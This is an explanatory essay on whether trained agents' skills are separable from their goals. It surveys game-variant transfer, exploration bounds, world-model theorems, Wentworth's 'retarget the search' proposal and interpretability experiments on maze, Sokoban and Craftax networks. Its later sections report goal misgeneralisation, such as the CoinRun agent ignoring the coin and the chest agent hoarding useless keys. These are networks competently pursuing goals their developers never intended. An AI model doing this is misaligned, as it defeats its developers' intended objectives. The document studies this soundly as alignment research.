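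Supporting many variants can also weaken an engine. In standard chess, the extra code more than halves the engine's speed with the handcrafted evaluation. The engine also rates 109 points below a version of Stockfish that covers fewer variants, so it should score about 35% against that version. But covering more goals didn't make it worse at every one. In three-check, where a player can also win by giving check three times, it is 278 points stronger than the same version.

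These variants often change the pieces or the board as well as the goal. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner experiment in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained networks to guide a tree search in various board games, including Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In misère Hex the moves are the same, but a player who makes the connection loses.

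A network trained on Hex for 20 hours won none of its 300 games of misère Hex against a network trained on misère Hex for equally long. The misère Hex network also won none of its games of Hex against the Hex network. The search still worked, but the networks guided it towards moves that were good for the opposite goal. Soemers and colleagues then trained the Hex network on misère Hex for another 20 hours, after which it won 98% of its misère Hex games against the network trained only on misère Hex. Its Hex training therefore helped with the new goal once it was retrained, although the retraining took as long as the original training. In the other direction, the misère Hex network retrained on Hex won only 45% of its Hex games against the network trained only on Hex.

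Researchers sometimes train a new system instead of reusing an existing one. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), they trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps on each altered set of chess rules. One of these sets changed only the result of stalemate, from a draw to a win.

A player that does no search has even less to rely on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's choice of move in about 526 million positions. They entered it in tournaments against five weakened engines and let it play on the website Lichess.

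| Game | What changes | Place among six | Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 3rd | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | The starting order of the pieces | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture them all | 6th | 8.4% |

In Horde, White still has to checkmate, so only Black's goal is new. Mészáros and colleagues' results table lets us compare how the network and the weakest engine did against the same four stronger engines. As White, the network won 20 games out of 200 and the weakest engine won 11. As Black, the network won 24 and the weakest engine won 54. The paper reports no draws, so the wins as Black are the games that White didn't win. The network did relatively worse with the new goal, even though the positions were unfamiliar to it as either colour. The paper's text says the network won 76 games as Black in the whole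 tournament, but the table is consistent with only 45, and 76 is the total for both colours.

The network's only input is the board, so nobody could specify that Black's goal had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal is to checkmate the opposing king, and White has no king in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, whose developers had already added the rules of Horde.

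### Heuristics that serve many goals

In reply to objections like the pawn example, Wentworth argues that a system can often generate a new heuristic when its goal changes. One way is to *relax* the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, for instance, the shortest route is easy to find if we ignore the walls, and its length is a useful estimate of the remaining distance.

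A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses such estimates. It always continues from the place where the distance travelled so far plus the estimated remaining distance is smallest. Suppose a robot in a large open hall divided into squares has to reach a square ten steps to its right. It can move one square at a time along a row or column. A search without an estimate examines all 181 squares fewer than ten steps away before the goal. A* examines only the ten squares that lead straight there if its estimate is the distance ignoring walls.

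The heuristic works for any destination, but it depends on the environment. Distance matters little, for example, in a building where most travel is by lift. Wentworth expects such heuristics to be common because many different goals are subject to the same constraints, such as physical laws and limited time and money. A busy person benefits from first finding a free hour, whether they plan to buy groceries or see a film.

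We can apply the same method, relaxation, to the pawn goal. If we ignore the opponent's ability to capture, every pawn now on the board survives, so the heuristic is to count the pawns. This needs no training, and with a search a few moves deep it would protect pawns from immediate capture. But it is probably much weaker than a heuristic produced by training, because it gives full credit for a pawn that is certain to be captured in ten moves.

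Wentworth also gives two reasons to expect training to produce a search that accepts many goals. First, search is recursive. A system that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first plan a route to Sacramento, and the same routine solves both problems if it accepts any start and end. Second, training tends to find compact solutions, and one general routine takes up less of a network than many special ones. The second reason requires training on varied problems, because for a robot that only ever goes to room 1, the recorded route is more compact than a planner.

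### Where Shah and Wentworth still differ

The AI researcher Rohin Shah debated this with Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah doubts that trained systems will mostly work by search, partly because search is slower than heuristics. A system that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating those plans, and changing the goal it uses to compare them may not help. When Wentworth cited A* as a search that doesn't try everything, Shah answered that one would have to replace its heuristic as well as its goal, and Wentworth replied by pointing to relaxation.

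Shah then distinguished two systems. One calls a search routine whenever it forms a subgoal. The other is a single search with one fixed goal, and Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics that serve only that goal. Wentworth said he had roughly the first kind in mind. Shah asked what would happen to the part that sets the search's goals. If we could replace it with a fixed goal without crippling the system, why wouldn't training already have done so, with reward as the goal? Wentworth answered that he would fix only the outermost goal and let the system set its own subgoals, since setting them is part of how the search works.

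Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why redirecting it would fail. But he expected systems to be "significantly more tuned to the domains they were trained on" and search to play a smaller role. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of a trained system's competence comes from search that would also work for a new goal.

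They disagree about people in the same way. Shah expects that one couldn't easily redirect an adult's search, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth expects that one could, though the result would pursue its goal far more single-mindedly than a normal person. As evidence that people have a retargetable search, he lists tasks a colleague had recently handled, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The list shows that one person can take on very different goals, but not that they are equally skilled at all of them. Wentworth thinks most people act mainly on stored solutions, and another commenter notes that people seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go.

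### The data needed for every goal

A chess engine has the rules from the start, so it needs computation but no new data to pursue a new goal. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn what its actions do. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more such a learner must explore if it doesn't yet know its goal.

Jin and colleagues study a robot that first explores for some episodes without any reward. It then stops exploring, receives a reward function, and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. There are S situations and A actions, each episode has H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning for one reward function known in advance takes SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every reward function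 takes at least S²AH²/ε² episodes, which is S times as many. Their algorithm takes S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, which is H³ times this lower bound.

The algorithm takes each situation in turn as a goal and learns policies for reaching it. It then collects data by following policies picked at random from this set, estimates the chance of each outcome of each action, and gives the estimates to an ordinary planner. It can ignore situations that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the expected reward. Ignoring them is a limitation when the goal is to reach one of them. If even the best policy reaches a room only once in a million attempts, a robot that never reaches it scores within one millionth of the best possible for the goal "reach that room". The robot counts as near-optimal even though its normalised performance is zero.

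The extra factor of S comes from having to know in much more detail where each action leads. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely, and the robot has tried it 10,000 times. If the robot knows beforehand that its goal will be to reach any of 500 particular rooms, it only needs to estimate the probability of ending up in one of them, and its estimate will be off by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Its estimates for individual rooms may be quite wrong, but most of those errors cancel out when added together.

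If the goal can be anything, the errors need not cancel. For example, if the goal is to reach any room that happened to come up more often than it should have, all the errors add up, and the robot overestimates its chance of success by about 12.5 percentage points. This is roughly 31 times as large as the error when they mostly cancel. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, removing the difference takes about 1,000 times as many trials, a factor equal to the number of rooms. The bounds describe the hardest environments, and by the same reasoning the extra factor should be small where each action can lead to only two or three places, as in an ordinary corridor.

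*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) confirms the factor by proving that every reward-free method needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² samples when the effects of actions can differ from step to step. Existing algorithms match this bound.

### A finite list of goals

Preparing for a long list of goals takes far less data than preparing for every possible goal. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the number of fixed reward functions is at most polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A and the horizon H, the data needed is the same as for a single reward function, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for M reward functions.

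| Goals | Data needed, ignoring constants and other logarithms |
|---|---|
| One known goal | SAH³/ε² |
| M goals | SAH³ log(M)/ε² |
| Every goal | S²AH³/ε² |

The logarithm appears because the same data can serve every goal on the list. Each additional goal is one more estimate that could be badly wrong, but the chance of a large error falls exponentially as data accumulates, so a little more data is enough to cover many more goals. Going from a thousand goals to a million only doubles log(M). If each goal had to be learned separately, the same increase would require a thousand times as much data.

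The logarithm also helps explain the last row. With 1,000 situations, there are 2^1000 goals that mark each situation as either good or bad. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so a list of all these goals brings back a factor proportional to S.

Some of these results hold only when the allowed error is very small. The bound for long lists in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which exceeds the main term unless ε is below about 1/(SH). With 1,000 situations and 50 steps, that means an error of less than 0.00002 in a total reward of up to 50. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* removes the extra term for M rewards, but leaves open whether this is possible for reward-agnostic exploration, where the goals are not used until exploration ends.

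### Memory and computation

Jin and colleagues count only the data and leave the planning to a separate program. We can also estimate the memory needed for a robot with 1,000 positions, four actions and trips of 50 steps. A world model that stores a complete table of where each action leads has 1,000 × 4 × 1,000, or 4 million, entries. A policy for one goal that lists an action for every position at every step has 50,000, so the world model takes up 80 times as much memory. With more than 80 goals, the world model takes up less memory than a separate policy for each.

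The planner has to compute a new policy each time the goal changes. It works backwards from the end of the trip and uses every entry in the table at each of the 50 steps, which takes about 200 million multiplications. A robot with a stored policy only looks up its next action, but the planner can also store the policy it has just computed and use it until the goal changes. Planning therefore averages 20,000 multiplications per move if the planner makes 10,000 moves for each goal, and 4 million if every 50-move trip has a new goal.

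## What must a mechanism contain if it succeeds at many goals?

A planner with an accurate world model can serve many goals. The converse is less obvious, because a system that serves many goals might have learned good reactions to whatever it sees instead of learning how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, for one class of goals, a system must learn a world model to succeed.

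### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about *goal-conditioned agents*, which choose an action based on a goal and the history so far, and always choose the same action for the same goal and history. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A building where the robot could fall down a staircase and never climb back up would break the last condition.

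A basic goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of basic goals that the agent must complete in order, and its *depth* is the number of basic goals in the sequence. "Eventually push the door, then be on the other side at the next step" has a depth of 2. If completing any one of several sequences satisfies the goal, its depth is that of the longest sequence.

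The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. The agent either achieves such a goal or doesn't, so J(M, g) is its chance of success. For every goal of depth n or less, the theorem requires

$$J(M,g)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,J^*(g)$$

which means that the normalised performance N(M, g) is at least 1 − δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

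Richens and colleagues prove that anyone can estimate how likely each transition is by giving such an agent goals and seeing only its first action for each one. A list of these probabilities for every state and action is a world model.

### Finding where the agent switches

Suppose the delivery robot gets through a heavy door on 70% of its pushes, and we want to find this number from the robot's choices. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

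- beep, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times
- flash a lamp, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times

The robot can always return to the door and has no time limit, so it can improve its chances only by choosing the better alternative at the start. If X is the number of successful pushes, the two alternatives succeed with probabilities Pr(X ≤ k) and Pr(X > k).

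| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

As we raise k, the best possible robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate happens to be exact here, but a robot with a 73% chance at the door would switch at the same point, so we can't tell 70% from 73% with ten attempts.

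A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8. With 100 attempts, the same robot must switch between 68 and 72, because the share of successful pushes varies less over more attempts.

### The error bound

If p is the true probability of the transition and p̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

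$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt adds two basic goals, pushing the door and getting a certain result, and the beep or flash adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. At that depth, the bound on the error for the door is 0.14 if the robot always does as well as the best possible agent, and 0.20 if its failure rate is 0.5. With 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.5, the bound is 0.06. When δ is small and n is large, a finer analysis shows that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

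Greater depth can make up for any failure rate below 1. A robot with a failure rate of 0.99 has the same bound at 10,000 attempts as a perfect robot has at 100. But this condition is demanding, because the robot must have at least 1% of the best possible chance of success on every one of these very long goals.

The bound limits absolute error, so an agent can satisfy it and still be ignorant of rare events. If a door opens on one push in 10,000, a robot that treats it as permanently shut makes the right choice in every test with ten attempts. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need to know only the more common transitions.

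### Experiments with agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. These are some of the average errors:

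| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked fairly well because the agents' average failure rates were much lower. The average error fell roughly with the square root of the depth that an agent could handle at an average failure rate of 0.04.

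Most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned. With 10,000 steps and 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 directly from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the 0.031 in the table.

These agents planned with an explicit world model, although the extraction method had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one, and the only evidence that they do is the theorem.

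### What this implies for separating competence from the goal

The transition probabilities describe the building, so they are the same whatever the robot is trying to do. Two robots that satisfy the theorem's conditions may work in completely different ways, but the transition probabilities we estimate from them can differ by at most the sum of their error bounds. So if G contains enough deep goals, competence over G requires predictive knowledge that doesn't depend on the goal. In principle, a planner could use this knowledge to pursue other goals, including ones the robot never practised.

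The robot may have no such planner. A stored table of the right action for every combination of goal and history would also satisfy the definition of a goal-conditioned agent, and we could extract the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but make no claim about how the agent uses it.

The theorem assumes that the agent accepts each goal as an input and pursues it well, so it presupposes, rather than shows, that somebody could overwrite the system's goal. It does not apply to a system that pursues one built-in goal, however competent that system is.

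The theorem also applies to a robot that is better at some goals than others. With δ = 0.4, a robot could achieve the best possible score on one goal and only 60% of the best possible score on another. The proof uses only a small family of goals for each transition, so a robot could handle all of those and still do badly on others because it plans poorly.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the next step. To reach a chosen set of states at that step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. A robot that needs to open either of two doors should push the first whether the doors open on 90% and 60% of pushes or on 20% and 10%.

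In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal and we can learn nothing about the probabilities from the agent's choices. With 20 states, there are more than a million sets of states that a robot might want to reach at the next step. It could choose optimally for all of them, and we still couldn't put any limit on a single transition probability. A large number of goals therefore doesn't make up for a lack of depth.

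Some goals with distant targets require just as little knowledge. If the goal is to reach room 3 with no deadline, a robot that wanders at random will succeed with probability 1 in the kind of environment the theorem assumes. Real delivery robots need a map partly because people want their parcels soon, but the theorem's measure of success doesn't include speed.

### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), has a similar-sounding conclusion. It concerns a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they vary, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the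 same event.

The proof supposes that a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by favoring whichever response makes their probabilities more unequal. So in the best regulators, all responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one response for each event and drop the rest without changing any outcome.

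Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's events. They acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful, but consider them needlessly complex. This sense of "model" is much weaker than the usual one. Richens and colleagues object that the function may be constant, so a regulator that always does the same thing can qualify. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper.

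Conant and Ashby's theorem also uses an unusual criterion for success, which is low entropy in the outcomes. A robot that takes every parcel to the same wrong room produces zero entropy, so it counts as a perfect regulator. The theorem therefore doesn't concern competence across different goals, whereas the theorem about general agents depends on how choices change with the goal.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They still defend an intuition similar to that of the original good regulator theorem, but argue for it differently, by considering how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task. Such an interpretation is possible even if no identifiable part of the agent works as a model.

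### New goals and new environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that can keep performing well through enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This conclusion is stronger than the later theorem's and is based on a different kind of competence, but neither result depends on how the agent was built or trained.

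Suppose a warning light and a door lock in the robot's building almost always change together. To pursue goals in that building, the robot needs to know how likely each combination of light and lock is after each action. Those probabilities could be the same whether the light triggers the lock or the lock triggers the light. If somebody unplugs the light, the robot has to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the door will still lock.

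Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. So even if we can freely replace a robot's goal in one building, the robot may do badly on all its goals after the building is renovated.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that the probabilities also leave some questions about single events open. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and each takes the robot to room 3 half the time. The robot presses the first and ends up somewhere else. The second button would have taken it to room 3 if exactly one button works each time, but not if they always work or fail together. The robot can't tell which is true from the probabilities alone, even if it knows them exactly.

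### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the original assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives and then carries out its choice perfectly has at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5, but its choices contain no information about the door. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For the door with 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

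Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals can be enough. "At most 7 successes in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of successes and failures, but a goal with just two sequences can also be informative. Suppose an optimal robot would rather attempt three successes in a row than a single failure, but a single failure rather than four successes in a row. Then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p must be between about 0.68 and 0.72. With more goals of this kind, the error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n.

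The theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive, since all states might look alike to the agent. But Cifuentes says all the "reasoning" happens at the first step, where the agent must know which alternative is more likely. After that, it can move at random until it has made the required attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow agents were penalised.

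Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal's failure rate with a limit on the average, which is closer to the situation in the experiments. If the average failure rate is δ̄ and each test has m attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\;+\;\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\,\bar\delta$$

plus a term that shrinks as 1/m. We can choose any γ between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.04, the two terms add up to about 0.08. More attempts shrink the first term but not the second, which is always larger than δ̄. This makes sense, because an agent with a low average failure rate could still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

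Nayebi considers goals about future observations and shows what agents with limited sight must remember to achieve them. Suppose a robot encounters two junctions that look identical. Turning left leads to a view of a red door 90% of the time at the first and 10% at the second, and the robot has to bet on whether it will see the door. If it has forgotten how it got there, it must bet the same way at both junctions. Betting on the door gives it a 90% chance of being right at the first and 10% at the second, where betting against the door would give it 90%. Relative to the best bet, its failure rates are 0 and 0.89, an average of 0.44. A robot with a lower average must have some memory that distinguishes the junctions. If no goal in G depends on which junction the robot is at, it can forget the difference without failing more often.

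## Do trained networks hold a goal that can be changed on its own?

Engineers who write a planner choose where it stores its destination, but nobody chooses where a network stores its goal when it learns from rewards. Training adjusts millions of numbers at once, and the network's skill and its goal, if it has one, are both somewhere among them. Researchers have partly redirected some small game-playing networks and found planning in others, but they have not yet shown that they can give a new goal at will to a network that plans ahead.

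### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes to "Just Retarget the Search". An engineer with very good tools for reading networks would find a trained system's internal concept of what we would like it to aim for, such as what its user intends, then find the system's general-purpose search process and make the concept its goal. This assumes that the system has such a concept and that training produces such a search process. Wentworth bases the first assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

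In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth asks that the search handle a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment, but not that it accept every goal. If the method worked, it would show that a trained network's goal can be replaced with any of a wide set of goals, and that the engineer doesn't need to know how to reach the new goal, because the network's own search would find a way.

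Wentworth claims that this would eliminate the "inner alignment problem", the risk that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose a good goal. They would probably have to write it in the network's own internal language and repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

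Rohin Shah also objects that the method needs nearly complete understanding of the network. He prefers methods that still benefit from partial understanding. In debate, for example, one AI system could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of the opponent's reasoning.

### A maze network with a movable target

Researchers were able to partly control a small network by understanding only some of how it works. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

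The network doesn't pursue one fixed goal in every maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In mazes where the two routes divide, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. A formula using three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. An ideal cheese-seeker's choice would depend only on the number of steps, but the network seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line.

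Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese's location in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes from its current input. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 grids with their values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the grids must affect behaviour through more than the location of the cheese.

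Then they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a place of their choice. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and averaged the probability of a correct move over the steps of the direct path. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with an edit in all 11 grids. These are per-step probabilities, not rates of reaching the target. A network that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it might still arrive after detours.

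The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. In terms of J, the goal is replaceable over places in the maze, but the network performs better for some places than others, and worse than when it sees real cheese.

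It is also unclear whether the edit changes the network's goal or its picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it while the network was running. The network then often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. The edit may likewise make the network register cheese where there is none. Swapping labels on the delivery robot's map similarly redirects the robot without changing its stored goal. But moving a label can't give the robot a different kind of goal, such as staying away from room 3, and moving the cheese marker can't give the network one either.

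The pull towards the corner seems to be partly separate from the pull towards cheese. The researchers found a second set of changes that made the network more likely to go to the top right. In one maze, they added these changes while subtracting the cheese changes, and got both effects at once. But each set worked in only one direction. Subtracting the corner changes didn't make the network avoid the corner, and adding the cheese changes didn't strengthen the pull towards cheese.

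### Planning towards a goal that never changes

The maze experiments don't show whether the network plans its route, but researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network for 250 million moves on puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. They didn't give it a world model or a planner. Its three layers run three times before each move.

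They looked for plans with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's own steps. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Each had 160 parameters, so they were unlikely to be solving the puzzles themselves.

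Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the player by altering these internal plans, which is better evidence than the probes alone that the network uses them.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that networks of this design solve 4.7% more puzzles if they process the starting position ten times before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a benefit from extra processing appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew for hard puzzles and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium ones without it.

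This is the kind of internal search that Wentworth's second assumption requires, except that nobody has shown that it accepts different goals. Every puzzle has the same goal, getting the boxes onto the targets, so nothing in training required the network to store that goal separately. The targets move from puzzle to puzzle, and the network reads their positions from the board, much as the maze network reads the position of the cheese. Researchers could try to make it register targets in the corners and see whether it plans to push boxes there, but that wouldn't let them give it a different goal, such as keeping the boxes apart. Altering one of its plans doesn't change its goal either, just as changing a delivery robot's route doesn't change its destination.

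### Grafting weights for a new goal

Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft, offers more goals. Players gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for a long series of achievements. In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush describes trying to redirect a network of about 5 million parameters that had played the game for a billion steps.

Bush first trained linear probes to identify which goal the network was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the network's input. A player's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next task obvious, so a probe can predict the task without finding a stored goal. Bush also tried to steer the network by shifting its activations along the directions the probes had learned, but this did not make it pursue other goals. He concludes that the network doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The evidence covers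 only the goals he tested and information that a linear probe can read.

A second method worked much better. It changed the network's *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same while the network plays.

1. Bush trained a copy of the network for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example only for killing cows. The training penalised large changes to the weights.
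2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. He copied only the most-changed weights into the original network and measured how much of the new reward it earned.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original network to do as well as the retrained copy.

Bush compared the weights that changed most under different rewards, and also tried grafting the weights for two goals together. He found no common set of weights that could be set to any goal, as the planner's single destination cell can. He concluded that the network has separate sets of weights tied to particular goals. These weights don't seem to direct any long-term planning, and training the network to gather coal may simply strengthen its existing reflexes for gathering coal. Bush therefore describes the network as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly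 retargetable, though he calls the results of the grafting experiment inconclusive.

The graft is small, but it may carry a lot of knowledge about how to reach the new goal. If each weight is a 32-bit number, 500 weights hold 16,000 bits, while naming one goal out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. Bush also needed 50 million training steps to find the weights.

Most of the new rewards were for things the original network had already earned rewards for doing once. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a small change can bring out a skill the network has practised. Bush suggests this limit may matter less for agents based on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from their training text.

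### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

A network can also pursue an unexpected goal without anyone editing it. Langosco and colleagues study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a network keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a purpose its developers didn't intend. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the network no longer does anything sensible.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

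Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the network's skill at staying alive. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the network.

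The intended goal was easy to teach once some training levels distinguished it from the alternative. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Before that change, the rewards did not favour "get the coin" over "get to the end", and running right was apparently easier to learn.

Other experiments show that the substitute goal can be hard to predict. When a network that had learned to go to a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another network was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When it was tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

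These networks don't necessarily contain a skill and a separate, wrong goal, as the CoinRun network shows. It was trained as two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the places the critic rated highly, it would have stayed at the wall. Instead it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor seems to have learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so the two parts learned different goals, neither of which was the intended one.

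A reflex to move right and jump over things would explain the actor's behaviour without any stored goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines the phenomenon by behaviour and does not require the system to represent its goal. By this definition, even the robot with the memorised route could count as having skill without the intended goal, if someone addressed the parcel to room 3 and the robot drove it smoothly to room 1.

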